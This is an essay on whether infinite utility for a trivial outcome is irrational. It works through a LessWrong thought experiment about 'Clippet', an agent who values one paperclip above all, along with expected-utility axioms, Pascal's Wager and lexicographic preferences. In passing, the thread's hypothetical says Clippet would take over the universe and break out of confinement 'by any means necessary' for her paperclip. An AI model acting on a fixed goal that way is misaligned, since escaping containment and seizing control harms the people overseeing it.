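# Infinite utility from a trivial outcome: whether it is irrational, and whether choices could reveal it

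## An agent who values one paperclip infinitely

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when she cannot be sure what her acts will lead to. Its main tool is the utility function, which assigns each outcome a number representing how strongly she wants it compared with the others. In the standard theory these numbers are finite, so however badly she wants something, a small enough chance of it is not worth the certain loss of anything else she wants. An agent with infinite utility for some outcome would give up everything else she cares about for any chance of it, however small.

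Philosophers have mostly discussed infinite utility for grand things, above all eternal life in heaven, which Blaise Pascal weighed against earthly pleasures in his wager. But an agent could in principle assign infinite utility to owning one paperclip. People disagree about whether she would be irrational or merely odd, and about whether the description of her means anything at all.

### The exchange on LessWrong

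The paperclip comes from "The Irrationality Game", a thread that a user named Will_Newsome started in October 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He asked readers to post beliefs they thought more likely than the rest of the forum did, give each a probability, and upvote comments they disagreed with. Most entries were about topics such as flying saucers and whether the universe is a simulation, but one commenter complained about all the talk of infinite utility and disutility.

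The commenter argued that utility measures preference, and that preference is a theoretical construct we use to predict what people will decide and do. On this view, to gain infinite utility from a thing, a person would have to be willing and able to give up infinite resources or opportunities to get it. Nobody has infinite resources, so the commenter concluded that nobody could have infinite utility. The commenter's idea of utility is close to what economists call revealed preference, the practice of inferring an agent's preferences from her choices.

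A second commenter answered that only the willingness matters. If a person wants something infinitely much and somebody hands it to her, she has infinite utility, no matter how much she could have given up for it. The thing may also be very easy to get. The commenter imagined Clippet, an agent who gives infinite utility to having a single paperclip and will do anything she can to make sure she has one. Clippet would probably still take over the universe to stop anyone from removing her paperclip, but she would have infinite utility the whole time. The commenter's objection to putting infinities into a utility function was that "it's stupid, not that it's impossible".

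That answer deals with the argument from resources, because how much someone would give up for a thing is separate from how much she has to give. A pauper can want something as intensely as a millionaire. The word "stupid" is less clear. It might refer to wanting a paperclip so much or to using infinite numbers to measure any desire, and nobody in the thread clarifies which.

A further commenter, whom the reply treats as the original objector, dropped the matter of resources and argued instead that infinite utility makes no difference to what Clippet does. At any moment she is applying large but finite resources to getting and keeping her paperclip. An agent who gave one unit of utility to having a paperclip and zero to everything else would do exactly the same, as would an agent who gave the paperclip a finite value vastly greater than all her other concerns combined. The commenter concluded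 that the theory that Clippet has infinite utility predicts nothing. Clippet's inventor accepted the equivalence but denied that it was an objection, because the infinite description and the one-or-zero description are the same theory on different scales, and neither is less testable than the other.

Another participant tried to find an agent whose choices would reveal that she valued something infinitely. Kind Clippet, like Clippet, gets infinite utility from having a paperclip, but she also gets one unit of utility if mankind survives the next century. She acts as Clippet would, except that she helps mankind when she can do so without risking the paperclip. The participant claimed that Kind Clippet behaves differently from any agent who assigns finite utilities to both outcomes.

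Three replies disputed this. In one, a commenter whom a later post calls Cata questioned whether anybody ever gets the chance to help mankind without setting back the paperclip goal at all. Every act seems to have some minuscule effect on every other goal, if only because it takes time, and if the paperclip's value is infinite, that effect decides the choice. Another reply was that infinity plus one is infinity, so the extra unit for mankind makes no difference and Kind Clippet is the same as Clippet. A participant answered that one could write her values as an ordered list of numbers, with the paperclip's number first and mankind's second, and compare lists the way words are ordered in a dictionary (a lexicographic utility). The participant granted Cata's point that in practice the first number would settle everything. Somebody then suggested shutting Kind Clippet in a box with no paperclips,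 where she could attend to mankind. The response was that she would break out and get a paperclip by any means necessary, preserving humanity along the way if convenient.

Cata's objection differs from the objection from arithmetic. Cata's is about how often an exact tie over the paperclip would come up. If ties are rare or never happen, Kind Clippet's second concern may never affect what she does, but it can still be true that she would save mankind if a tie arose. If the arithmetical objection works, she has no second concern, because no number could reflect it.

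### Lotteries and expected utility

In the standard theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and decision theorists treat an act as the lottery it leads to. The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to a sunny day at the coast, 0 to a rainy day there, and 6 to a day in a museum whatever the weather. If the chance of sun is 0.7, going to the coast has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she goes there. If the chance of sun falls to 0.5, the coast has an expected utility of only 5, so she goes to the museum. At 0.6, both options have an expected utility of 6, and she is indifferent between them.

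So far the numbers have come from nowhere. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive them from an agent's preferences between lotteries, provided that the preferences meet four conditions. Write L ≻ M when the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, and L ≽ M when she either prefers L or is indifferent between the two. Write pL + (1 − p)N for the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are then:

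- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries, though the comparison may come out even.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: if L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every probability p greater than 0. Mixing L and M with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves the preference as it was.
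- Continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M and M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N. Some gamble between the best and the worst of the three is better than the middle one, and some such gamble is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, an agent satisfies all four conditions exactly when there is a function u, giving a real number to each outcome, such that she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value of u. Such an agent chooses *as if* she were maximising the expected value of u, but she need not calculate it or have any numbers in her head.

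The proof starts by assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. It then compares any outcome x between them with gambles that yield the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. By continuity, some of these gambles are better than x and some are worse. By independence, raising p always improves the gamble. So the agent's preference between x and the gamble switches at a single value of p, and that value is u(x). For the agent deciding about the coast, the museum has a utility of 0.6, because she is indifferent between the two trips when the chance of sun is 0.6.

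Independence then lets us replace each outcome in any lottery with the gamble that she finds equally good. The result is a single gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and its chance of the best outcome is the probability-weighted average of the u values, which is the lottery's expected utility. She wants that chance to be as high as possible, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility. Without continuity, the procedure can fail at its first step, because there may be no probability at which the agent switches.

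The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends of the scale was arbitrary. By the theorem, if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b, for any positive number a and any number b. If we double all the numbers in the example and add 5, the sunny coast has utility 25, the museum 17 and the rainy coast 5. At a 0.7 chance of sun, the coast trip now has an expected utility of 19, compared with 17 for the museum, so she still goes to the coast.

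*Pinpointing Utility*, an essay from the same community as the Clippet thread, illustrates this with a day spent as a whale. If a normal day is the zero and a tasty sandwich is the unit, the whale day might be worth 500. If the whale day is the zero and some larger pleasure is the unit, a normal day might be worth −400. Utility in this sense is not something that anyone *experiences*, so the negative number does not mean that the person is miserable on every normal day. Likewise, when the thread describes Clippet as already having infinite utility, that need not mean that she is in a state of infinite bliss.

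The ratio between differences stays the same under every change of zero and unit. The step from the museum up to the sunny coast is two thirds of the step from the rainy coast up to the museum, both on the old numbers (4/6) and on the new ones (8/12).

Clippet has one concern, so there is only one difference in her utilities, between having the paperclip and not having it, and nothing to compare it with. On the standard theory, 1 and 0 represent her perfectly well, and so do a trillion and 0. It therefore makes no sense to ask how *much* she wants the paperclip, finitely or infinitely. (Her inventor's remark that one can trivially rescale the infinite description to 1 and 0 goes further than the theorem allows, because no finite multiplier turns 1 into ∞.) Kind Clippet has two concerns, the paperclip and mankind, so it makes sense to ask whether the utility difference for the paperclip can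 be infinitely larger than the one for mankind.

### Four things called infinite utility

People use the phrase "infinite utility" for at least four different things, and arguments against one of them often have no force against another.

One is the literal value ∞, added to the real numbers with the rules that ∞ plus any finite number is ∞ and that any positive probability times ∞ is ∞. Textbooks usually present Pascal's wager this way. Heaven has utility ∞, so any positive chance of heaven has a higher expected utility than any finite reward. This is also the natural reading of what the thread's participants wrote about Clippet.

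Infinite preference is a different idea, and it doesn't require infinite numbers. An agent infinitely prefers X to Y, relative to a worse outcome Z, if she prefers every positive chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the certainty of Y. For Kind Clippet, let X be having the paperclip while mankind dies out, Y be mankind surviving while she has no paperclip, and Z be mankind dying out while she has no paperclip. If she infinitely prefers X to Y, she will take a one-in-a-billion chance of X, with Z otherwise, over the certainty of Y. This contradicts continuity, which requires that some chance of X be small enough that she would rather have Y. An agent who gives X the value ∞, and Y and Z finite values, will infinitely prefer X to Y. The reverse does not hold, because such a preference can be represented in other ways, such as the dictionary-style lists from the thread.

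A gamble can also have infinite expected utility although every prize is finite. The standard case is the St Petersburg game, which goes back to 1713. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and if that happens on toss n, the player gets a prize worth 2ⁿ units of utility. The chance of that prize is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize adds exactly 1 to the expected utility, and since there are infinitely many possible prizes, the sum is infinite. Yet whatever the player wins is finite, and so less than the game was supposedly worth before she played.

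Finally, a utility function may be unbounded, meaning that all its values are finite but have no upper limit. An agent who counts each additional happy life as one more unit of utility has such a function. Online discussions often confuse this with infinite utility, but an agent with unbounded utility need not give infinite value to anything. Unbounded utility matters for the St Petersburg game, which requires an agent who can find prizes worth 2ⁿ for every n.

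Clippet's case concerns the literal value ∞ and infinite preference. Nothing in her situation grows without limit, since she either has a paperclip or does not, and a second paperclip is worth nothing extra to her. Kind Clippet's case adds another yes-or-no matter, which makes four possible outcomes. With only four outcomes, a St Petersburg game is impossible, and a utility function can be unbounded only if one of the four already has infinite utility. Objections to games with endless prizes, and to adding up happy lives without limit, may be good, but they do not apply to Clippet.

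### Two acts to choose between

The disagreement is easier to follow with a definite choice in view. Suppose that Kind Clippet can do one of two things.

| | Chance that she has the paperclip | Chance that mankind survives the century |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Act B | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Suppose also that the value she places on the paperclip doesn't depend on whether mankind survives, and vice versa, so that the two values add. Many real concerns would not add this way, but the assumption keeps the case simple. For an agent with finite utilities, the expected utility of an act is then the probability of getting the paperclip times its value, plus the probability that mankind survives times the value of survival, regardless of how the two outcomes are correlated.

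Let the survival of mankind have utility 1 and the paperclip utility W. Act A then has an expected utility of 0.50W + 0.90, and act B has 0.51W + 0.10. Even an agent who values the paperclip ten times as much as survival chooses A, because A gives her 5.90 and B gives her 5.20. B's extra 0.01 chance of the paperclip is worth only 0.10 to her, which is less than the 0.80 she would lose from the lower chance of survival.

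If Kind Clippet puts the paperclip first, as her inventor intended, she chooses B. She gives up eighty percentage points of mankind's chance of survival to gain one percentage point in the chance of a paperclip. The three views disagree about whether she can coherently be said to do this *because* the paperclip has infinite utility for her.

On the first view, she is defective, because infinite utility either breaks the arithmetic an agent uses to compare her acts or violates a condition that every rational agent must meet. On the second, she is coherent but unusual. Her preferences form a consistent ranking that a suitable kind of utility can represent, and she differs from other agents only in what she cares about. On the third, the claim that she has infinite utility is meaningless, because an agent who gave the paperclip a large enough finite value would also choose B, and no choice could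 distinguish the two.

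## The case that infinite utility is defective

The view that Kind Clippet is defective looks strongest when we take her infinite utility literally and try to calculate with it. The extended real numbers are the real numbers together with ∞ and −∞. Here ∞ stays the same when we add a finite number to it or multiply it by a positive number. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, also sets 0 × ∞ equal to 0 and ∞ + ∞ equal to ∞, and leaves ∞ − ∞ undefined.

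Suppose now that the paperclip has utility ∞ and the survival of mankind still has utility 1. The two acts come out as follows:

- Act A: 0.50 × ∞ + 0.90 = ∞
- Act B: 0.51 × ∞ + 0.10 = ∞

So if Kind Clippet maximises expected utility with these numbers, she is indifferent between A and B, although her inventor meant her to choose B. She doesn't care about B's slightly better chance of a paperclip or mankind's much better prospects under A.

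A wider gap between the chances makes no difference. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) quotes an example from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, in which one act gives an agent a 0.99 chance of heaven and another a 0.01 chance. Jeffrey thought it clear that she "would and should strongly prefer" the first. But 0.99 × ∞ and 0.01 × ∞ are both ∞, so on the standard calculation she ranks the two acts equally. Kind Clippet would likewise rank a 0.99 chance of a paperclip equally with a 0.01 chance.

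Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, imagine a dial that controls the probability of the infinite prize. Kind Clippet's expected utility stays at ∞ as we turn the dial down from 1 to 0.5 and then to one in a billion, and drops only when the dial reaches 0. She would therefore let us take away almost all of her chance of a paperclip without objecting at any step, but would let mankind die out rather than lose the remaining one-in-a-billion chance. It is hard to see what desire could make sense of these choices.

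### The failure of independence

Any agent who infinitely prefers the paperclip to mankind's survival violates continuity, whatever numbers we use to describe her, and her inventor might happily accept that. Giving the paperclip a utility of ∞ also makes her violate independence, which is harder to accept.

Let P be the certainty of a paperclip and N the certainty of none, and suppose that mankind dies out either way. P has utility ∞ and N has utility 0, so she prefers P to N. Now mix each half-and-half with P. Mixing P with itself gives P, whose expected utility is ∞. Mixing N with P gives an even chance of a paperclip, whose expected utility is ½ × 0 + ½ × ∞, which is also ∞. She is therefore indifferent between a certain paperclip and a coin toss for one. This violates Independence, which requires her to prefer the first mixture because she prefers P to N and the other half of each mixture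 is the same.

Bartha gives a version in which the original preference is between two finite outcomes. Without a paperclip, Kind Clippet prefers mankind's survival (utility 1) to its extinction (utility 0). But if each outcome is mixed with the same small chance of a paperclip, both mixtures have infinite utility, so she no longer prefers survival. Her concern for mankind affects her choices only when she has no chance of a paperclip.

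These failures also raise the question of why she should maximise expected utility at all. Bartha attributes this objection to the philosopher Edward McClennen. The usual justification is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which covers only agents who satisfy the axioms. An agent with a utility of ∞ doesn't, so the theorem gives her no reason to multiply her utilities by probabilities and add them up. The rule could still be justified for her in some other way, but that justification would have to explain why she should treat a 0.01 chance of what she most wants as no worse than a 0.99 chance.

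### Pascal's Wager and mixed strategies

Philosophers worked out the full consequences of these ties in their discussions of Pascal's Wager. On Hájek's reconstruction, the argument has three premises. Rationality requires you to give some positive probability p to God's existence. It also requires you to perform the act with the highest expected utility, if there is one. And your utilities are these, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are any finite numbers:

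| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₁ | f₃ |

"Wagering for God" means adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death. Its expected utility is p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₂, which is ∞. The expected utility of wagering against God is p × f₁ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. Pascal concludes that you must wager for God, however small p is.

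Hájek grants the premises that most critics have attacked, and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose you toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. You have a one-half chance of an act worth ∞ and a one-half chance of an act worth something finite, so the expected utility of tossing the coin is ½ × ∞ plus a finite number, which is ∞, the same as for wagering outright. The same is true if you wager for God only if a die lands on six, or only if your lottery ticket wins. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies, and any that gives you some chance of wagering for God has infinite expected utility.

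The argument also works without a coin or a ticket. If you ignore the whole matter and go for a beer, there is still some chance that you will end up wagering for God, perhaps because of a conversation in the bar. Multiplying that chance by ∞ gives the beer infinite expected utility as well. Hájek says the same of people who practise devil worship to avoid belief, since they too should allow that they might fail. He credits the philosopher Antony Duff with the essentials of this argument, though Duff wrote as if the probabilities were the same for everybody. Hájek uses the agent's own probabilities, so he has to explain why they should never be zero.

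One explanation is a principle called regularity, on which a rational agent gives probability 0 only to contradictions. Regularity is controversial, but Hájek points out that he doesn't need anything so general. He only needs the agent to give some positive probability, for whatever reason, to ending up with the prize whichever act she chooses.

An obvious objection is that if the coin lands tails, you seem to have the same reason to wager for God as before. The philosopher Bradley Monton developed this objection in 2011, arguing that if it was rational to toss the coin once, it is rational to toss it again after every tails. With probability 1, the coin eventually lands heads and you wager for God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pascal's Wager* covers the debate.

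The philosopher Robertson replied that this depends on the device. If you roll a die with four sides, then one with nine, then one with sixteen, and so on through the square numbers, and wager for God if any of them lands on 1, the chance that you never wager for God is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which is exactly one half. Easwaran and Monton answered that you could finish the infinite series in a moment and then start again. They proved that with uncountably many attempts you would wager for God with probability 1, but conceded that nobody could physically make that many.

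Even if Easwaran and Monton are right about the dice, I doubt this saves the argument. A tie makes tossing the coin again permissible, not compulsory. After tails you might go for a beer instead, and as Hájek notes, your expected utility is still infinite whatever you do next. Monton assumes it has become finite, which is true only if you have no chance left of wagering for God.

### When every act is permitted

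The argument carries over to Kind Clippet. She could guard her paperclip, melt it down, or leave it on the beach while she swims. Each act leaves some chance that she ends up with a paperclip, if only because a stranger might give her one. So each has infinite expected utility, and none is better than any other. Hájek concludes more generally that if every act has the same expected utility, practical reasoning is useless. Since it plainly isn't useless, he takes the argument as a reductio of using such infinite utilities in decision theory.

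We also couldn't learn what she values from her choices. If she melted down the paperclip, we couldn't infer that she didn't value it infinitely, because melting it down maximises her expected utility as well as anything else does. If she guarded it, we couldn't infer that she did value it infinitely. An agent who gave infinite utility to a postage stamp could guard the paperclip too, because guarding it would still leave her some chance of getting a stamp.

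An agent who gives a paperclip utility 1 and everything else 0 strictly prefers a 0.99 chance of a paperclip to a 0.01 chance, but an agent who assigns it ∞ does not. This undermines the claim, accepted by both sides of the LessWrong exchange, that Clippet would behave exactly like the first agent. It also conflicts with her inventor's statement that she would do anything she could to make sure of having a paperclip, because with a utility of ∞ she has no reason to improve her odds once she has any chance of one.

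This problem can also affect people who don't accept Pascal's premises, by an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Pascal's Revenge. On Pascal's description of your situation, each of your acts has infinite expected utility. If you give that description even a tiny positive probability, each act still has infinite expected utility, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is infinite. Clippet is less likely to cause this problem for others. Whether God offers an infinite reward is a question about the world, and you may be unsure of the answer. Clippet's utility for a paperclip is a fact about Clippet, and learning it gives you no reason to assign infinite utility to paperclips yourself.

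### Infinity minus infinity

The calculations so far have always given an answer, even if it was always the same one, but they may give none if an agent also assigns −∞ to something.

To see why ∞ − ∞ has no value, suppose we call it 0. MathReference's *Measure Theory, Measure Space* does this and notes the drawback. The sum 1 + ∞ − ∞ then depends on how we group it. It equals 1 when grouped as 1 + (∞ − ∞), but 0 when grouped as (1 + ∞) − ∞, because 1 + ∞ is ∞. Any other finite value c has the same problem, since the two groupings give 1 + c and c. Calling it ∞ avoids that inconsistency but treats good and evil differently for no reason. If we reversed the sign of every utility, the same sum would have to equal −∞.

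The first case is an agent who assigns infinite utility to two goods, a paperclip and a stamp. Her expected utilities are all defined, because they involve only sums such as ∞ + ∞, but they distinguish between her options no better than before. She is indifferent between having both things and having only the stamp, and between a 0.99 chance of both and a 0.01 chance of either. She can't value the paperclip more than the stamp, because both have the value ∞. How *much* more she values one than the other also has no answer, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined. The standard theory represents strength of preference by the ratios between differences in utility, and these ratios are no longer available.

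The problem is worse if an agent assigns infinite utility to one outcome and negative infinite utility to another. Suppose that Clippet gives utility ∞ to having a paperclip and −∞ to being shut in a room with a magnet. An act that gives her a 0.9 chance of the paperclip and a 0.1 chance of the magnet has an expected utility of 0.9 × ∞ − 0.1 × ∞. That is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Reversing the probabilities gives another act whose expected utility is undefined, so the calculation can't compare the two. This isn't indifference, which would require their values to be equal. If her preferences depend on the calculation, they violate completeness. If every act has some chance of both outcomes, she can't evaluate any of them.

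One natural way to value a single paperclip infinitely is to assign utility ∞ to having it and −∞ to not having it. Every gamble with some chance of each outcome then has an undefined expected utility, because calculating it means adding ∞ and −∞.

*Infinite ethics* (Bostrom, 2016) describes a related problem for ethical theories that add up all the good and bad in the world. Modern cosmology allows that the world may contain infinitely many happy and unhappy people, and so infinite amounts of good and bad. Since anybody can affect only a finite amount, these theories seem to imply that it never matters what we do. Bostrom's infinities come from the number of people, whereas an agent like Clippet needs only two objects and strong enough feelings about them for the problem to arise.

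### Breaking the ties

The immediate reply is that a 0.99 chance of the infinite prize is obviously better than a 0.01 chance, so if expected utility doesn't distinguish them, we should choose the act that makes the prize more likely. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed this principle for Pascal's Wager, writing that when expectations are infinite, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its probability" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

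Schlesinger's principle produces much of the behaviour that Kind Clippet's inventor wanted. She chooses B over A because B gives her a 0.51 chance of the paperclip and A gives her 0.50. She also stops swapping guaranteed paperclips for coin tosses. The judgement behind the principle is very plausible. As Hájek and Jackson report, Jackson and Rogers argue that probability should matter even more with infinite goods than with finite ones, because the stakes are much higher.

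But the principle probably does not rescue *expected utility*. Hájek accepts that Pascal might have done well to adopt it, but replies that Pascal's argument as it stands is still invalid. The principle is a new premise, needed only because the rule of maximizing expected utility gives the wrong answer. For finite prizes, the preference for better chances already follows from the axioms. Bartha notes that adding it for infinite prizes seems ad hoc unless it belongs to a systematic account of preference, and that it conflicts with the idea that an agent should be indifferent between acts with equal expected utility.

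Once the principle is in place, if every act gives Kind Clippet some chance of a paperclip, the infinite utility never determines her choice. When she compares A with B, both expected utilities are ∞, so she decides by comparing the probabilities of a paperclip, 0.50 and 0.51. She would have reached the same decision by giving the paperclip utility 1 and everything else 0.

The principle doesn't restore her kindness, either. Suppose that two acts each give her a 0.50 chance of the paperclip, but mankind has a 0.90 chance of surviving under one and a 0.10 chance under the other. Both acts have infinite expected utility and the same probability of the prize, so she is still indifferent. To make her choose the act that is better for mankind, we need a second tie-breaker, which compares the finite parts of her expected utilities when the probabilities of the infinite part are equal. The resulting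 rule ranks acts first by the chance of a paperclip and then by mankind's chances. It may be a good rule, but it is different from maximising a sum that contains ∞.

The principle does not apply when both an infinite good and an infinite evil are possible, because the expected utilities are then undefined rather than infinite and there is no tie to break. We would need a further principle to weigh a better chance of the paperclip against a greater risk of the magnet. With two infinite goods, under the principle, the agent should choose whichever is more probable, even if they would much rather have the other. Bartha's relative utilities and the surreal numbers that Hájek discusses are more systematic repairs, but they replace the single value ∞ with values that can reflect differences in probability.

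### A fault in the number

The argument shows that an agent can't guide her choices by putting ∞ into the standard formula. Whether it also shows that Kind Clippet is irrational depends on whether ∞ describes her correctly.

Her inventor described somebody who prefers B to A, and who would presumably prefer a 0.99 chance of a paperclip to a 0.01 chance. The agent in the calculations has neither preference. If we test independence on the preferences her inventor had in mind, the earlier counterexample disappears, because she prefers a certain paperclip both to none and to an even chance of one. The indifference came from the rule that ½ × ∞ = ∞, and nothing in her description required it. Indifference between a certain paperclip and a one-in-a-billion chance of one would be hard to defend, but her inventor didn't describe somebody with that indifference.

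The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar diagnosis in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which is mainly about how to compare things like unending streams of value. The extended reals contain only one positive infinite value, so all infinitely valuable things must count as equal. In his summary of the work, Ord attributes most of the trouble to this limited number system.

Pascal had a reason to keep ∞ that Kind Clippet lacks. He thought salvation was the best thing possible, and wrote that "unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it". Hájek argues that this gives Pascal a dilemma. If the value of salvation can't be increased by addition, as with ∞, then it seems that multiplying it by a probability can't reduce it, and the coin toss is as good as the wager. If multiplying by a probability does reduce it, then something better than salvation is conceivable, which Pascal's theology rules out.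 Kind Clippet has no such theology. She thinks that a paperclip and the survival of mankind together would be better than a paperclip alone, so she should never have accepted that ∞ + 1 = ∞. She needs a way to say that the paperclip always takes priority while mankind still has some value. She would still violate continuity, which may be a good reason to call her irrational, but the arithmetic of ∞ doesn't settle whether she is.

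## The case that the agent is coherent and only unusual

Kind Clippet's inventor wanted an agent who always puts the paperclip first and still cares about mankind. A pair of ordinary numbers for each act can describe such an agent, though the single value ∞ can't. The first number is the chance that she has the paperclip, and the second is the chance that mankind survives. Act A is (0.50, 0.90) and act B is (0.51, 0.10). She compares the first numbers, and looks at the second only if the first are equal. She chooses B, as her inventor intended, because 0.51 is greater than 0.50.

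She also cares about mankind again. Given a choice between A and an act worth (0.50, 0.10), she chooses A, because both acts give the same chance of a paperclip and mankind does better under A. With a utility of ∞ for the paperclip, she was indifferent between all three acts.

These pairs of chances are expected utilities. We can assign a utility of (1, 1) to having the paperclip while mankind survives, (1, 0) to the paperclip alone, (0, 1) to mankind's survival alone, and (0, 0) to neither. The average of these utilities, weighted by probability, is the pair of chances we started with. So she calculates expected utility as an ordinary agent does, and differs only in comparing the results in dictionary order.

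### Which axioms she satisfies

She violates only continuity. This defence would be weak if she broke the same conditions as the agent with a utility of ∞. We can write any three lotteries L, M and N as (l₁, l₂), (m₁, m₂) and (n₁, n₂), with the chance of a paperclip first and mankind's chance second.

- Completeness: if l₁ and m₁ differ, the larger one decides. If they are equal, l₂ and m₂ decide, and if those are equal too, she is indifferent. So she can compare any two lotteries.
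- Transitivity: suppose that L ≽ M and M ≽ N. Then l₁ ≥ m₁ ≥ n₁. If l₁ is greater than n₁, she prefers L to N. Otherwise all three are equal, so l₂ ≥ m₂ ≥ n₂, and again L ≽ N.
- Independence: suppose that L ≻ M, and mix each with N, keeping a probability r of the original lottery. N contributes the same amount to both mixtures, so their chances of a paperclip differ by r(l₁ − m₁) and mankind's chances differ by r(l₂ − m₂). Since r is positive, each difference keeps its sign, or stays at zero. Whatever decided between L and M therefore decides between the mixtures, and in the same direction.

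The coin toss that was a problem for ∞ is not a problem here. If mankind dies out either way, a certain paperclip has the value (1, 0) and a coin toss for one has the value (0.5, 0), so she prefers the certain paperclip.

Continuity fails for the three outcomes used earlier to illustrate infinite preference: X, the paperclip alone; Y, mankind's survival alone; and Z, neither. She prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so continuity requires some gamble between X and Z, with a positive chance of X, to be worse than Y. But a gamble that yields X with probability q, and Z otherwise, is worth (q, 0), which beats Y's (0, 1) for every positive q. When q is 0, the gamble is Z, which is worse than Y, so no gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. On a scale from Z at 0 to X at 1, Y would have to be above 0 but below every positive number, and no real number is.

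Continuity also fails at the other end of the scale. She prefers both goods to the paperclip alone, and the paperclip alone to neither. A gamble that yields both with probability p, and neither otherwise, is worth (p, p). For any p below 1, she prefers the certain paperclip, because she won't risk it at all for mankind's sake. In general, when she strictly ranks three lotteries, continuity fails if exactly two give her the same chance of a paperclip, and holds otherwise.

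No single scale of real numbers could replace the pairs, even if we gave up taking averages. For every chance p of a paperclip, the scale would have to place (p, 1) above (p, 0), leaving a gap between them. The gaps for different values of p could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are uncountably many values of p and only countably many fractions.

Suppose we keep the averages and ask only for a real-valued utility that never reverses her preferences. That utility must give mankind zero weight, because any positive weight would outweigh the paperclip when the difference in the paperclip's chances was small enough. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) describes a similar collapse for lexicographic preferences generally, where all the continuous real-valued utilities that respect them are multiples of a single one.

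### Hausner's theorem

McClennen's objection was that an agent with infinite utility has no reason to maximise expected utility, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't cover her. A theorem Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 does cover Kind Clippet. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a modern statement of it: an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when we can assign each outcome a list of d real numbers, for some whole number d, so that she prefers whichever lottery has the lexicographically greater expected list. Continuity holds exactly when one number is enough, and the theorem then reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

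The theorem works because independence makes an agent's preference between two lotteries depend only on the direction of the change in probabilities from one to the other. For Kind Clippet, we can draw each change as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with the paperclip's chances increasing to the right and mankind's increasing upwards. Any arrow that points even slightly right is an improvement and any that points even slightly left is a worsening, so the boundary between them is a vertical line. If she satisfied continuity, she would be indifferent to changes along that line, and one number, measuring how far right an arrow goes, would represent her preferences. But she prefers up to down, so we need a second number to measure movement along the line.

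With more outcomes, the boundary may be a plane or something with more dimensions, and her preferences may divide it again. Each division leaves a boundary with one dimension fewer, so the process ends if there are finitely many outcomes. An agent with four possible outcomes never needs more than three numbers, and Kind Clippet needs two.

With infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be infinite, as when an agent infinitely prefers each good in an endless series to the next. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) describes the general construction, in which the places in the list can form any ordered set, as long as any two lists that differ have a first place where they differ. Hausner and Wendel proved in 1952 that every ordered vector space fits inside a space of such lists.

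Her preferences fix these numbers less tightly than an ordinary agent's preferences fix her utilities. We can change the zero and the unit in each place separately, and also add any multiple of the paperclip number to the mankind number. If we add ten times the paperclip number, A becomes (0.50, 5.90) and B becomes (0.51, 5.20). The second entries are now the expected utilities of the earlier agent who valued the paperclip ten times as much as mankind's survival and chose A. Kind Clippet still chooses B, because she compares the chances of the paperclip first, and B's is higher. So it makes no sense to ask whether the paperclip has some finite value for her on top of its priority.

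### Planning with two priorities

Hausner's theorem does not determine how many numbers the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues give a simple condition under which two are enough. Suppose one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it, and the agent's preferences among the other outcomes satisfy continuity. She then compares lotteries first by the probability of avoiding the terrible outcome and, if those probabilities are equal, by their expected utility given that she avoids it. The terrible outcome gets (−1, 0) and every other outcome gets (0, v), where v is an ordinary utility.

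Losing the paperclip would be a terrible outcome of this kind for an agent who stopped caring about mankind once her paperclip was gone. Kind Clippet differs slightly because even without a paperclip she would rather mankind survived.

The paper also covers agents who make a series of decisions, using a Markov decision process. In this model, an agent moves from state to state, and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on her present state and action. The paper assumes that a past event either leaves her preferences about the future unchanged or makes the future irrelevant to her. She can then value a course of events step by step, adding the reward for the present event to a weighted value of the rest. The rewards are lists and the weights are matrices, instead of the single numbers used in the usual theory. The matrices allow higher-priority entries in the value of the rest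 to affect lower-priority entries in the total.

In one example, the agent has four moves, and leaving certain states carries a 0.1 chance of disaster. From one state, she gives up a high reward on the right because going left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so she goes right for the reward.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite process with discounting, such an agent always has a fixed plan that is best from every starting state and never requires her to randomise. An agent who maximises mankind's chances on condition that she keeps at least a 0.5 chance of a paperclip may sound more moderate, but her best plan may require randomising and may depend on where she starts. Constrained agents like her violate independence as well as continuity, and Shakerinava and colleagues trace these problems to the violation of independence. They conclude that the basic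 properties of good plans don't depend on continuity.

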